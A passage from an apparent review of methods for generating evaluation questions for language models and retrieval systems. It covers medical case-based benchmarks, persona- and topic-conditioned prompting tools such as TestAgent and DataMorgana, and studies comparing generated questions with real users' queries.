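All eight models scored higher than the doctors for correctness, six of them by a statistically significant margin. All eight scored lower for key information, but with only 30 reports those differences could be due to chance. The doctors had the highest total score for answers, but that ranking is uncertain because the raters agreed much less about answers than about questions. The reliability of their averaged scores was 0.33 for answers and 0.81 for questions, where 1 is perfect.

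Mistral 7B, a small model, ranked second for its questions and last for its answers. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the raters may have preferred its short questions, which closely followed the style of the examples. A high score for a question is weak evidence that the same model can write a sound answer to it.

Some models also picked the wrong decision point. Hunyuan asked about treatment when the report did not yet support a diagnosis, and Zhu and colleagues say it should have asked which tests to do next. None of the four criteria directly covered this fault. No students sat the exam, so the study cannot show whether the questions separate strong candidates from weak ones.

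### Questions from published case reports

Case reports are public, and their authors often explain why they ruled out other diagnoses. Wu and colleagues started with 98,994 reports from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. They kept the 28,313 that contained the word "differential", a sign that the author had compared possible diagnoses. A model turned these into questions and graded the reports. They then removed reports with major gaps, fewer than two plausible alternatives or no stated diagnosis, which left 19,428.

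A model from a different developer then checked each question against its report for invented facts, wording that gave away the diagnosis, and too little information to reach the answer. This left 14,489 items. The test set consists of 897 of these with especially clear and demanding reasoning.

Four physicians reviewed 100 randomly chosen items and found no invented details in 98% of them. In 92%, the diagnosis was faithful to the report and a reader could reasonably infer it. The reasons were faithful and relevant in 93%. If diagnoses in the test set failed at the same rate, about 70 of its 897 items would have an answer that is wrong or that a reader couldn't reasonably infer. The test set's stricter selection may have lowered that number.

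The one full example in the paper seems to have this fault, even though it passed a check designed to catch it. The question describes a woman with a breast lesion and stops when she chooses surgery. Her biopsy had shown ductal carcinoma in situ, a common early cancer, but the correct answer given is sebaceous carcinoma, a very rare one. The reasons listed for that answer depend on how the tumour cells looked and took up stain, which the question doesn't describe.

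OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, gave the right diagnosis on 47.0% of the test set in a single attempt, and on 64.5% at least once in ten attempts. Some of the misses may be due to flawed questions.

Physicians checked LiveClin more thoroughly. Wang, Guo and colleagues had 239 physicians confirm that each question matched its case and could be answered from the information available at that stage. The finished test has 6,605 questions on 1,407 cases. In a separate comparison, physicians approved 92.5% of the questions written by other physicians, 84.5% of those written by a single generator model, and 93.0% when a second model criticised the generator's drafts and sent them back for revision.

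For 100 reports, the two models cost about $222 and the physician authors $4,534. The researchers estimate that each new edition needs $3,500 for generation and $45,000 for quality control, most of it presumably for physicians' time.

Doctors tend to publish a case because something about it is unusual, so neither benchmark is representative of typical clinical cases. Wang, Guo and colleagues had clinicians label each case as rare or common, and most models' scores differed by less than five percentage points between the two groups. This is only partly reassuring, because even a published case of a common disease probably had something unusual about it.

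### When several answers are defensible

Even a question about what is already in a record can have several good answers. Cahoon and colleagues had a model write narrower readings of 100 BRIE questions, such as one limited to a particular time period, along with an answer for each reading. Physicians found at least one additional valid reading for 87 of the questions. When the researchers scored each response against the approved answer it matched best, the share of expected facts that the responses contained rose by 12 percentage points.

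Choosing the most favourable key is bound to raise scores, so 0.12 is an upper estimate of how much a single key lowers a model's score. The change also moved one set-up with the Kimi model from tenth to fourth in the ranking, though the best and worst systems kept their places.

Questions about what to do probably leave more room for disagreement, so a retrieved textbook or guideline passage can help check the answer key. For Mrs K., a guideline could confirm that the angiogram is the usual next test and name the alternative for patients with poor kidney function. The builder could add that alternative to the key or state that her kidneys are normal, as in the repaired question. For a legal case, the builder needs the statute in force at the time, because a later amendment can make a correct decision look wrong.

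The search should use only the facts from before the cut. If the recorded diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a query for "pulmonary embolism" will return passages that make it look obvious, and probably nothing on chest infections. A textbook cannot confirm what happened to a particular patient, and it is a poor check on a case published because it departed from the textbook. Where the passage and the record conflict, an expert has to decide whether the doctor made a mistake or had a good reason. Zhu and colleagues propose retrieval from medical knowledge bases to improve answers, but they did not test it.

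### Privacy and outside checking

Privacy rules often prevent outsiders from comparing a question with its source. Anyone who wants the records behind the Chinese exam questions must submit a research proposal to the corresponding author and a data committee, and may not use the records commercially or share them publicly. Zhu and colleagues also warn that a generated text can identify an unnamed patient by combining symptoms, personal details and treatments. A rare disease in a small town might identify someone, though Mrs K.'s age and operation do not.

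One way to protect patients is to change the details of their cases. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical safety benchmark, physicians rewrote real requests for specialist advice. They added, removed and altered details that did not affect the question, such as exact ages, laboratory values and medication lists, until nobody could match a case to a patient. Specialists then reviewed the results. Because no original record matches the published case, even a reader with access to the hospital's files would need a list of the changes to compare the two. The changes also create a medical risk, because a laboratory value that seems irrelevant to the recorded decision may matter to somebody proposing a different one.

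For BRIE, fifteen physicians reviewed 675 generated questions using the full charts. They judged 83.7% clinically relevant and 73.3% naturally phrased, and checked for details leaked from the admission note. The final set has 508 questions. Cahoon and colleagues release it with the de-identified notes so other researchers can check an answer against the patient's history.

Anyone can check a question against the public case report or court judgment it came from, but models may have trained on the same text. Wang, Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5, a 2025 model, answered every question correctly in up to 45.0% of older cases, but in nearly ten percentage points fewer of the cases published after its training data ended. They attribute the gap partly to memorised cases and partly to medical knowledge that had changed since, and they plan to replace the whole test every six months.

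## Prompting by topic and by user role

Depending on its instructions, a generator model can turn the same paragraph on vaccine storage into an exam question, a nurse's question or a web search. A topic-conditioned prompt limits the questions to a named topic and the passages the retriever found for it. With role-play framing, the model writes as a particular kind of person. TestAgent combines both in one short prompt.

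### TestAgent's prompt, part by part

To generate opening questions, Wang and colleagues tell the generator model that it is a user of a domain-specific model, such as a medical one. They ask it for "different user questions" on a topic to evaluate that model's understanding of the domain. The questions must be fact-based, logically structured and answerable from the retrieved passages, which come at the end of the prompt. Adapting the prompt to a new field requires changing only the domain, the topic and the passages.

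The role is meant to control the voice of the questions, but it contains little detail. A user of a medical model could be a patient, a nurse, a student or a software tester, and the prompt gives no age, level of knowledge or reason for asking. The stated purpose of evaluating the model's understanding also conflicts with the role, because it is an examiner's purpose, while a patient wants to know whether to see a doctor.

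The topic sets the subject of the question and determines which passages the retriever passes to the generator model. The legal test has two topics, and the test on Shanghai's housing fund has eight, including loans and repayment. TestAgent also keeps a general list of marking criteria for each topic and fills in the details for each question, so a question that strays from its topic would be marked against the wrong criteria.

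The retrieved context supplies the facts, such as a disease's symptoms or causes.

The answerability requirement should stop the model from generating questions that the source can't answer, but it also rules out much of what users ask. A parent who wants to know whether a child's rash can wait until Monday will not find the answer in a field that lists symptoms. The model may also fail to follow the instruction. For example, the criteria for the question on emergency treatment of allergic shock describe the treatment as "immediate on-site rescue upon occurrence". Adrenaline, the standard first treatment, appears only in the lists of medications, with nothing to show that it comes first.

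### Exam questions in a user's name

One of TestAgent's published questions is "What are the main clinical manifestations of SARS?" "Clinical manifestations" is a textbook term for symptoms. Someone worried about having SARS, a severe lung infection, would more likely describe a fever and a cough, and might not know the name of the disease.

All eight published questions on the disease topic name the condition, and none describes a person or a situation. Three are about symptoms, two are about prevention, and the others are about causes, emergency treatment and the blood-gas criteria for respiratory failure. Each one except the blood-gas question matches a field in the disease record and reads like the field name turned into a question.

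The questions about hospital departments are slightly more realistic. A patient with a referral letter might well ask which diseases the department of interventional radiology treats, but seems less likely to ask how the endocrinology department is "connected to other medical departments".

Eight questions are a small sample. The source records are also in Chinese, so translation into English may have made the wording stiffer, but a translator would not have removed a patient's age or symptoms.

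A more realistic question could have come from the same record on allergic shock, which lists hives and difficulty breathing among the symptoms and food among the causes. An invented example is "My husband ate prawns an hour ago. Now he's covered in a rash and he can't breathe properly. What do I do?" Here the target model has to recognise the condition before it can give the treatment.

The follow-up questions sound even more like an exam. In the one conversation that Wang and colleagues print, the simulated user first asks about emergency treatment, then about causes, then about pathogenesis (how the disease develops), and later about further "physiological processes" involved. Someone dealing with a real emergency would not ask this series of questions. The pattern comes from the follow-up prompt, which gives the generator model the scoring criteria and the scores so far, and tells it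 to target the points where the target model did badly, without revealing them. This is a sensible way to test knowledge, and oral examiners do much the same. Wang and colleagues also say that it mirrors realistic interaction with users, but this conversation doesn't support that claim.

### An examiner who may not mention the text

*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) generates questions on electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, both to train models and to test them. The prompt tells Llama 3.3 70B that it is a teacher or professor setting an examination with free-text answers. The model receives chapters from medical literature, and the prompt tells it to vary the difficulty and the question words. The method uses no retriever, and the prompt names no topic.

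A model that has just read a passage tends to write questions as though the reader had it too, so Ahrens and colleagues use much of their prompt to require that every question make sense by itself. They ban phrases such as "in this work" and "given provided context", along with questions about figures, tables, authors or the study itself.

The prompt includes examples of good and bad questions. "What are the symptoms of Corona" is good, while "What are the symptoms of the disease described" is bad because nobody can answer it without the document. Asking how many patients a study included is also bad, because it tests knowledge of a paper rather than of medicine. A second version of the prompt, for multiple-choice questions, keeps the role and the bans and tells the model to write three plausible wrong options.

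The role of examiner at least fits the output, since these are exam questions and a reader can take the score as an exam result. The SARS question would look normal among them.

Exam questions generated from one prompt can still be narrower than an expert's. Ahrens and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, on generated questions. On 534 generated multiple-choice questions checked by an expert, it scored 88.2%, compared with 81.7% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. A cardiologist also supplied ten factual questions and 40 more complex ones, which asked for lists or relationships between findings, for example. On the complex questions, the trained model did slightly worse than the same model without the extra training. The prompt had asked for "different difficulties", but this did not produce the kind of variety found in the cardiologist's questions. The prompt is probably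 not the only cause of the weaker result, since the model was also trained on material from the same literature as the multiple-choice questions.

### Drawing users and question types at random

Prompting with one fixed role tends to produce one kind of question. Filice and colleagues built DataMorgana, a tool for companies and public bodies that randomly selects a user type and question type each time it generates a question. The person setting it up defines several "categorizations", such as the user's expertise or the phrasing of the question. Each contains mutually exclusive categories, and each category has a plain-language description and a probability. A hospital's user categories might be patients, doctors and public health officials.

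For every item, the software picks a document at random and draws one category from each categorization. It puts the descriptions into the prompt with the document, and the generator model writes a question and an answer. Because the draws are independent, the probability of a combination is the product of its parts:

$$P(c_1, \dots, c_k) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p_i(c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the category drawn from categorization $i$, and $p_i(c_i)$ is the probability the builder assigned to that category. The default setup has five categorizations with two, two, four, two and two categories, giving 64 combinations.

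The table shows two possible draws from the default categories. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Categorization | First draw | Probability | Second draw | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | Open-ended | 0.75 | Single fact | 0.25 |
| Premise | User mentions own situation | 0.40 | Direct question | 0.60 |
| Phrasing | Long and natural | 0.30 | Short search query | 0.20 |
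| Wording | Unlike the document | 0.50 | Like the document | 0.50 |
| Expertise | Novice | 0.50 | Expert | 0.50 |
| **Whole combination** | | **0.0225** | | **0.0075** |

In a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the first combination would appear about 22 times and the second about seven. Given the paragraph on vaccine refrigerators, the first might produce "I've just started at a clinic and the fridge with the jabs in it was really warm this morning. What am I supposed to do with them?" and the second "vaccine refrigerator temperature range".

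The prompt applies the user's characteristics only to the question. The answer must stay close to the document's wording regardless of the user, so a novice's question does not get a simplified reference answer. Like the prompt in *ECG-LLM*, this prompt also forbids references to the document.

DataMorgana draws from each category independently, but real users' habits go together. Experts may type short queries full of technical terms, and worried patients may write whole paragraphs. DataMorgana will combine an expert with everyday wording as readily as with technical wording, unless the builder writes a category that ties the two together. Independent draws can also produce a prompt for a search query of under seven words that explains the user's situation, which is hard to write. The probabilities are estimates. Filice and colleagues leave them to a domain expert who knows what traffic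 to expect, but an expert who has never seen the system's users has to guess.

To demonstrate DataMorgana, Filice and colleagues imitated COVID-QA, a set of questions that biomedical experts wrote from research papers. They specified clinical researchers as the users and asked for short, naturally phrased questions, both factual and open-ended. One result was "Is COVID more infectious than MERS?" A fixed prompt to the same model produced a longer question, which asked for the main routes of transmission early in the Wuhan outbreak and then which of them was more significant. The experts' questions include "What is RANBP2?", and DataMorgana's are closer to them in length, partly because the researchers looked at a sample of the experts' questions before choosing the categories. The experts also wrote from documents, so their questions aren't authentic user questions either.

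The gain in variety is easier to measure. One test counts the questions that share four consecutive words with another question in the set. For the collection meant for citizens' questions, 98% of the fixed prompt's questions had such an overlap, compared with 67% of DataMorgana's. For the COVID papers, the figures were 92% and 37%.

DataMorgana's more varied questions scored lower than the fixed prompt's when Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, rated how well the source document answered each question. On a scale converted to run from 0 to 1, DataMorgana scored 0.82 on the citizens' collection and the fixed prompt scored 0.96. The fixed prompt also scored higher on the other three collections. Filice and colleagues suggest that the fixed prompt did better because it leaves the model free to choose any type of question. A model that has to ask an open-ended question as a novice may have to ask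 something that the document only partly answers. A builder who uses many roles can therefore expect to discard more questions.

### The LiveRAG competition

The LiveRAG competition, held in spring 2025, used DataMorgana for its test questions. The organisers, Carmel, Filice and colleagues (2025), report in *SIGIR 2025* that 25 teams each answered 500 questions within two hours, using systems that searched about 15 million web documents. The competition had two sessions, with different questions except for 105 used in both.

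The set-up had seven categorizations. One controlled the type of answer, such as a single fact, a list or a comparison, and another varied the amount of bad spelling and grammar. Each question also had a novice, expert, researcher or journalist persona. Comparison questions and questions with several aspects required at least two documents.

The published examples vary in quality. One asks what happened to DJ Khaled, a music producer, after he showed his credit card in an online video, which somebody might well type. Another asks which solar cycles a temperature study of the Qilian mountains identified. This question makes sense only to someone who already knows the study, although DataMorgana's standard prompt requires questions that readers can understand without the document.

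Retrieval improved answers to the questions. The organisers scored correctness from −1 to 2. Without any documents, Falcon3-10B, the model that every team had to use for its answers, scored 0.34 and 0.31 in the two sessions. Every team scored higher than this baseline, and the best scores were 1.20 and 1.23.

The personas' contribution is less clear. Carmel and colleagues rank the teams by overall score and do not break the results down by persona, so the ranking would not show whether a system served experts well but novices badly. Most teams had also used DataMorgana to train and test their systems beforehand, so their scores may partly reflect skill at answering DataMorgana's questions in particular.

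### Templates from real posts

*ChronoPlay* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) takes its phrasing from real people, so the generator model doesn't have to infer how a user writes from a description such as "novice". The team started from about 108,000 posts on Reddit, Discord and other sites, and built tests for assistants that help players of three video games (*Dying Light 2*, *Dune: Awakening* and *PUBG Mobile*).

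They kept the posts that asked genuine questions and sorted them into 21 topics, from refunds to game mechanics. GPT-4o then replaced the names in each question with placeholders, so that a question about pre-order rewards on two named platforms became a template for any two platforms. The model also wrote a persona of 50 to 100 words based on what the post revealed about the player, unless it revealed too little. Software removed near-duplicates, and experts reviewed the rest.

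All facts about the game come from a separate collection of wikis and official update notes, not from the templates. He and colleagues call these sources authoritative, although some are Fandom pages or a community wiki, which players write.

A template with placeholders makes a poor search query, so GPT-4o first turns it into a specific question and makes up an answer. The embedding of this pair is used to search for passages that resemble a real answer and for the persona that fits best, if any is close enough. GPT-4o then discards the invented pair and writes the actual question and answer from the template, the passages and the persona. A model then checks the quality of the item, and if the item fails, the process starts again with another template on the same topic.

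To find out which parts mattered, He and colleagues removed them one at a time. They generated four questions from each of 600 documents: one with the full process, one without the invented question and answer, one without the persona, and one without the template. Three judge models chose the question that seemed most authentic, meaning most like one a real player would post. Three veteran players did the same for 150 other sets, and the majority decided the choice for each set.

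Both the judge models and the players preferred the full process, and the version without templates did worst by a large margin. Removing the persona therefore did less damage than removing the players' phrasing, which suggests that giving a model a persona is a weak substitute for showing it how people phrase their questions.

The judge models found the questions without personas clearest, while the players again chose those from the full process. He and colleagues suggest that models treat directness as clarity, and that players need some context to understand a question. A builder who relied only on judge models might have removed the personas because they seemed to make the questions less clear.

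All four questions in each comparison were generated, so the test shows only which version seemed most like a player's question. The winner could still look artificial beside a real post. Some of ChronoPlay's rules make that likely. Its quality check gives the lowest mark to any question that can be answered with yes or no, though players surely ask whether a game is worth buying. The prompt also requires exact hardware models and place names, which a confused beginner may not know.

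The posts also show how often people ask about each topic, which TestAgent and DataMorgana have no data on. He and colleagues use these counts to set the mix of questions and to change it as interests shift. The mix affects the score, so a builder who guesses it makes the score depend partly on that guess. For *Dying Light 2*, the share of questions on game mechanics rose from 17.6% to 31.3% between two periods. The best retriever found 55% of the relevant passages in the first period and 42% in the second, and He and colleagues attribute the fall to the increase in these harder questions.

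The method needs a place where users post many questions. Players have several such places, but a government office with a new internal assistant probably has none.

### A few examples from experts

A domain without posts may still have a list of frequently asked questions. In *ExpertGenQA*, Shahgir, Lim and colleagues (2025) found 147 expert-written questions with answers in documents from the United States Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety. They sorted the questions by hand into three styles: applying a policy, dealing with a scenario, and clarifying a term.

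GPT-4o first lists the topics in each passage. The software then adds up to ten expert questions in a single style to the prompt as examples. The model writes a question on each topic in turn. The examples show the model how to phrase its questions, and the topic list keeps it from writing every question about the most striking part of the passage.

With ten examples, this method produced 7,140 distinct questions from 17,622 attempts. Ten examples picked at random, without sorting or topics, produced 3,658 distinct questions from 17,400 attempts. The method's questions covered 94% of the topics in the documents, compared with 73% for the questions generated from random examples.

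Shahgir and colleagues also used the questions to train a small retriever, which they tested on the 147 expert questions. It ranked the right passage first for 37% of them, up from 24% before training. Training on questions generated from random examples gave 31%. The 147 expert questions had also served as the prompt examples, so the test favours both methods over any that did not use them. The researchers removed close copies, but the style and subject matter would remain. The comparison between the two methods is fairer, though one had nearly twice as many training questions.

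The experts' questions often describe a difficult situation. One asks whether a railway has to report an accident in which a driver hits a signal stand at a level crossing when no train is present. Some of the generated questions do this well, such as one about an employee who tests positive for drugs after an accident, although the drugs had not affected the work. Another begins "In Scenario 4, if the employee injured during a smoke break", which refers to a numbered example in the source. The prompt in *ExpertGenQA* does not prohibit such references, and good examples did not prevent this one.

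### What ratings of realism can show

Shahgir and colleagues also had GPT-4o rephrase the generated questions to match the experts' style without changing their meaning. A reward model, trained to predict how people would rate a text, scored the rephrased questions much higher than the originals, and higher than the questions the experts had written. A second reward model also scored them much higher than the originals. The rephrasing added no content, so the scores largely measured style, a problem that could affect any rating of generated questions.

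Wang and colleagues had human experts rate TestAgent's questions on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 4.93 for relevancy (whether the question suits the domain and topic), 4.80 for scenarios (whether it has a realistic user context) and 4.90 for coherence (whether the conversation stays on topic). The paper does not give the number of experts or questions.

The score for scenarios is hard to reconcile with the published examples, which contain no user context. The experts may have judged whether a user could conceivably ask the question, and almost any sensible question about a disease passes that test.

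Wang and colleagues also cite the small variance of the ratings, 0.013 for scenarios, as a sign of strong agreement. If the experts gave whole numbers, individual ratings that average 4.80 must have a variance of at least 0.16, the value when four in five are 5 and the rest are 4. In that case, the published figure must be the variance of averages, perhaps one for each expert or domain. Averages can be nearly identical even when experts disagree about which questions are unrealistic.

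The larger problem is that the experts rated no real questions for comparison, so nobody knows how to interpret TestAgent's 4.80. If the same experts had given real patients' messages 4.9, TestAgent would be slightly behind. But they might have given them 4.2, because patients ramble, leave things out and change the subject. In that case, TestAgent's very high coherence score would be a sign that its conversations are too tidy. Zhu and colleagues' raters similarly gave some models' exam questions higher marks than questions written by doctors.

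Experts who rate questions one at a time also can't see what the set lacks. Each question about symptoms may be plausible, but the set may contain far too many of them and no questions from patients who don't yet have a diagnosis. To detect this, a builder has to compare the whole set with a collection of authentic questions.

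## Comparing generated questions with what people ask

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared a generated test with questions from real students. They were building MiNIonek, a chatbot for the Faculty of Mathematics and Information Science at the Warsaw University of Technology. It searches the faculty's web pages and PDFs for answers about timetables, scholarships, courses and paperwork.

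For the generated set, the researchers used the default interface of Google's Gemini Notebook (formerly NotebookLM), which wrote 1,851 questions from the documents. For the authentic set, they surveyed enrolled students about what the students had recently needed to know, which yielded 322 questions from 89 students after duplicates were removed. Two people who study at the faculty and had assembled the documents matched each student question to the page that answers it, if there was one. The same two people also derived a list of topics from the students' questions, and the researchers then applied this list to both sets.

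| | Generated | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Sources (pages or documents) touched | 165 | 53 |
| Share of the three most-used sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share of the three largest topics | 37.3% | 59.0% |
| Questions with no single static source | 0% | 49% |

"What administrative conditions must a student meet to register for the next semester?" is typical of the generated questions, but students wrote "Session end date?" or just "Timetable?" Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but only 8.3% of the generated ones. Thesis procedures made up 1.2% of the students' questions and 6.3% of the generated ones. Gemini Notebook generated no questions about the academic calendar, which made up 7.5% of the students' questions.

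Set size explains some of the difference in sources, because only 165 student questions had a source, while the 1,851 generated questions had many more chances to cover a page. Size does not explain the difference in topics. Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions and compared their topics with those of the full generated set. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The divergence from the full generated set was 0.203 for the student set, but only about 0.016 for the samples.

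The 157 student questions without a single static source depended on personal circumstances or live data, or were too vague to match to a document. They were common in the topics students asked about most. Only 47% of the questions on class schedules had such a source, and only 30% of those on syllabuses and elective courses.

### Finding the right page

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three retrieval set-ups with Hit@5, the share of questions for which the correct source is among the first five results:

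$$\text{Hit@5} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[r_i \le 5]$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $r_i$ is the rank of the correct source for question $i$, and the bracket is 1 if $r_i$ is at most 5 and 0 otherwise.

The set-ups scored 0.82–0.90 on the generated questions and 0.53–0.55 on the 165 student questions that had a source. The best set-up found the right page for about 90 (28%) of all 322 student questions.

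A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would score 0.545 on the student questions, the same as the best retriever, but only 0.233 on the generated set. The comparison is slightly unfair to the retrievers, because the five pages can be chosen only after seeing the students' questions. Still, it shows that a Hit@5 of 0.55 is weak evidence of good retrieval when a few pages answer most of the questions. Averaging the score over pages as well as over questions would expose a system that works only for the popular pages.

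The change in topics does not explain the whole fall in Hit@5, which also dropped within six of the seven largest topics the two sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where the students' broad keywords matched the main schedule page and the generated questions were too elaborate for the retriever.

### Beyond one faculty

Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that the study covers one institution and that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Gemini Notebook ran on its default settings, without the personas and question types that a tool like DataMorgana draws at random. A builder could have asked for shorter questions. Hit@5 measures whether software finds a page, so it can't show whether a model answering from memory would do worse on the students' questions.

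Search logs suggest that the survey was not the only reason the questions were short. In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) analyzed 1,000 queries from the logs of the Danish National Encyclopedia, which has about 240,000 articles. The queries averaged seven words, and only 21.0% were well-formed sentences. Questions generated from the articles averaged 10–20 words, depending on the style.

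Adding keyword search to an embedding search had different effects on real queries in the two studies. In Warsaw, it raised Hit@5 from 0.849 to 0.896 on the generated questions but lowered it from 0.545 to 0.527 on the students' questions, a drop of three questions. In the encyclopedia, it raised the share of real queries that returned any source from 62.6% to 72.2%. Encyclopedia users often type the name of a subject, which is likely to appear word for word in the right article, while a short query like "Timetable?" probably matches many pages on a faculty website. The length of real queries is therefore a poor guide to which retriever will work best for them.

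In *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025) also found that systems consistently scored lower on human questions than on generated ones. They used four datasets, each with about 100 questions of each kind. Two of the datasets came from the software company Pega and used questions people had asked its internal assistants. An expert had already removed irrelevant and nonsensical questions from one of the Pega sets, so such questions do not explain the lower scores there.

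The best evidence on tests of knowledge comes from climate science. Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared the textbook benchmark ClimaQA with 6,070 questions that people had asked chatbots about the climate. A language model labelled each question's topic, purpose and expected form of answer. As many as 60% of the benchmark questions were for looking up a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among users' questions. Users more often wanted advice or help with writing. The benchmark also had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition. The differences in purpose and form remained among questions on atmospheric science alone.

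This makes a ClimaQA score weak evidence of how well a model serves the public, though it is not a fault in a benchmark intended to test graduate-level science. Liu and colleagues did not measure how much worse models do on the users' questions, because open-ended questions from chat logs come without answer keys.

### Why the questions differ

A student who types "Session end date?" doesn't know the date, may not know what the faculty calls that period, and can't be sure that any page gives the date. A generator model has all of this information from the page when it writes a question.

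The model sees the answer before writing the question, so it can write one that fits the answer exactly. One of the human questions that van Elburg and colleagues used is "How many state parks are there in Virginia?", where the answer depends on the year. One of the generated questions is "What award did Ethan Peck win at the 2009 Sonoma International Film Festival?" Hardly anyone would know enough to ask this without already knowing the answer. Such precise questions also need less evidence. On the generated sets, the top passage was usually enough, while on most of the human sets, a system that retrieved only one passage did worse than systems that retrieved several.

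The model also borrows the document's wording. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 100 search tasks, each with a short background story. People had already written queries for these tasks after reading only the story. Eight models then wrote their own queries, and the researchers checked these for concepts that were prominent in the relevant documents but absent from the story and every human query.

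In one story, a friend is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to Britain. A person might search for "mad cow disease symptoms in humans", but a model wrote "NHS guidance prion disease symptoms classic vs variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob". When the models saw only the story, 6.84% of the concepts in their queries were of this kind, not counting generic words. This rose to 8.02% when they also saw excerpts from relevant documents, and to 10.16% when they saw a list of the documents' key terms.

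Most of the problem therefore existed before the models received any document, presumably because they had learned the technical terms in training. But the measure is rough, since human reviewers judged that only 45.5% of a sample of these concepts would have required research. Many of the rest were things an ordinary person could know but probably wouldn't type.

Passages also do not show how many people need the information in them. A generator working from a faculty's documents cannot account for the fact that hundreds of students need the timetable and a handful need the thesis rules. It will not produce questions about anything the faculty has never published, so the 0% in the Warsaw table follows from the method.

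### Wording against complexity

Questions that borrow a document's wording can make a test much easier. In *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026) used DataMorgana to write 1,000 questions from web documents. They independently varied whether a question was simple or complex and whether its wording was close to the document's or distant from it. BM25 retrieved ten passages for each question, and Falcon-3-10B, a small model from 2024, wrote the answers.

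The researchers scored retrieval by mean average precision (MAP), which is 1 if the source document always ranks first and decreases as the document ranks lower. They scored each answer by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the reference answer.

| Wording | Complexity | Questions | Retrieval (MAP) | Answer similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | Simple | 252 | 0.547 | 0.637 |
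| Close | Complex | 265 | 0.566 | 0.672 |
| Distant | Simple | 265 | 0.237 | 0.578 |
| Distant | Complex | 218 | 0.164 | 0.578 |

Distant wording lowered the average retrieval score from 0.557 to 0.201. Wording changed answer similarity by 0.076, or 13%, while complexity changed it by 0.018, or 3%. Complexity changed the answer scores only when the wording was close, so the table doesn't fit Fensore and colleagues' description of the two effects as additive. Their own explanation is that complexity stops mattering once the retriever has missed the document.

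Complex questions also scored higher than simple ones, which is a reason to doubt that similarity to a reference answer measures correctness well. Wording would probably matter less with embedding search instead of BM25. Because all the questions were generated, the study shows how sensitive one system is to wording but doesn't measure how much real users' wording differs from that of the documents.

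In the same study, Fensore and colleagues examined how finely a builder should divide questions into categories. They generated 3,272 questions that varied in complexity, answer type or wording, with two, four or eight categories for each. They then calculated the standard deviation of the average answer scores across categories. For complexity, it rose from 0.007 with two categories to 0.035 with four and 0.053 with eight. For answer type and wording, it peaked with four categories, at 0.044 and 0.047 respectively.

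Four kinds of wording are probably enough for most builders. The case for eight levels of complexity is weaker than it looks because some of the smallest categories had about 40 questions, so their averages vary more by chance. People also found the finest categories hard to tell apart. Two annotators who checked 60 questions reached only 28.6% agreement, even when choosing the same broader parent category counted as a match.

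### Weighting topics by demand

A builder who knows how often people ask about each topic can correct the mix without writing any new questions. The overall score is a weighted average,

$$S = \sum_t w_t\,a_t,$$

where $a_t$ is the model's accuracy on topic $t$ and $w_t$ is that topic's share of the questions. Suppose a model answers 50% of the questions on class schedules correctly and 90% of the rest (both figures are invented). With the Warsaw shares, the generated set gives

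$$0.083 \times 50 + 0.917 \times 90 = 86.7\%,$$

and the students' shares give

$$0.270 \times 50 + 0.730 \times 90 = 79.2\%.$$

The model's answers are the same in both cases. Each schedule question has a weight of about 3.25, and every other question has a weight of about 0.8.

The weights are estimates. With 322 questions, a share of 27.0% has a margin of error of about five percentage points, so the corrected score could be from about 77% to 81%. The true margin is wider because the 89 students often gave several questions each.

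Weighting cannot help with a topic that has no generated questions, like the academic calendar in Warsaw. It also assumes that a model does equally well on generated and real questions about the same topic. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on simulated consumer panels, makes the general point that reweighting leaves a bias when responses differ within a group. They did differ in Warsaw, where retrieval was worse on real questions than on generated ones within most topics. More than half of the students' schedule questions had no static source, so giving extra weight to answerable schedule questions uses them to represent questions of a different kind.

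One argument against using demand at all is that, in medicine for example, a rare question may be the one where a wrong answer does the most harm. Weighting by frequency would almost hide a model's failure on it. When nothing is known about demand, equal weights are a reasonable default. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this for difficulty. If nobody knows at which difficulty level two models differ, spreading the weight evenly over all levels gives the best worst-case result. Reporting accuracy for each topic lets readers apply their own weights.

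The choice of documents can bring the mix of generated questions closer to what people ask from the start. Liu and colleagues found that topics in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reports closely matched the topics people ask about, with cosine similarities of 0.82 to 0.88. A test built from those reports would probably have covered climate policy, which ClimaQA's textbooks hardly covered.

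### Rewriting in users' words

Shortening a generated question may not make it behave like a real one. Hussain and Nielbo had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, rewrite generated questions as keyword phrases. They then tested a retrieval method in which a model invents an answer and the software searches for similar passages. Compared with a combined keyword and embedding search, this method raised the share of queries for which sources were found by 32.9 percentage points for the rewritten questions, but only 14.2 points for the real queries. The rewritten questions also still had a richer vocabulary than the real queries.

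Giving the model real queries to imitate seems to work better. In *Can Retrievers Find the Same Paper from Different Aspects?*, Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026) generated 2,095 search queries for 210 machine learning papers. A model first summarised the main points of reviewers' public discussions of each paper, which show what readers noticed. For each point, software found five human-written queries about the same aspect of a paper, such as its method or results, to give the generator model as examples. The researchers also matched the mix of aspects to that of the human queries, then discarded the 36.1% of generated queries that overlapped too much with the paper's title and abstract.

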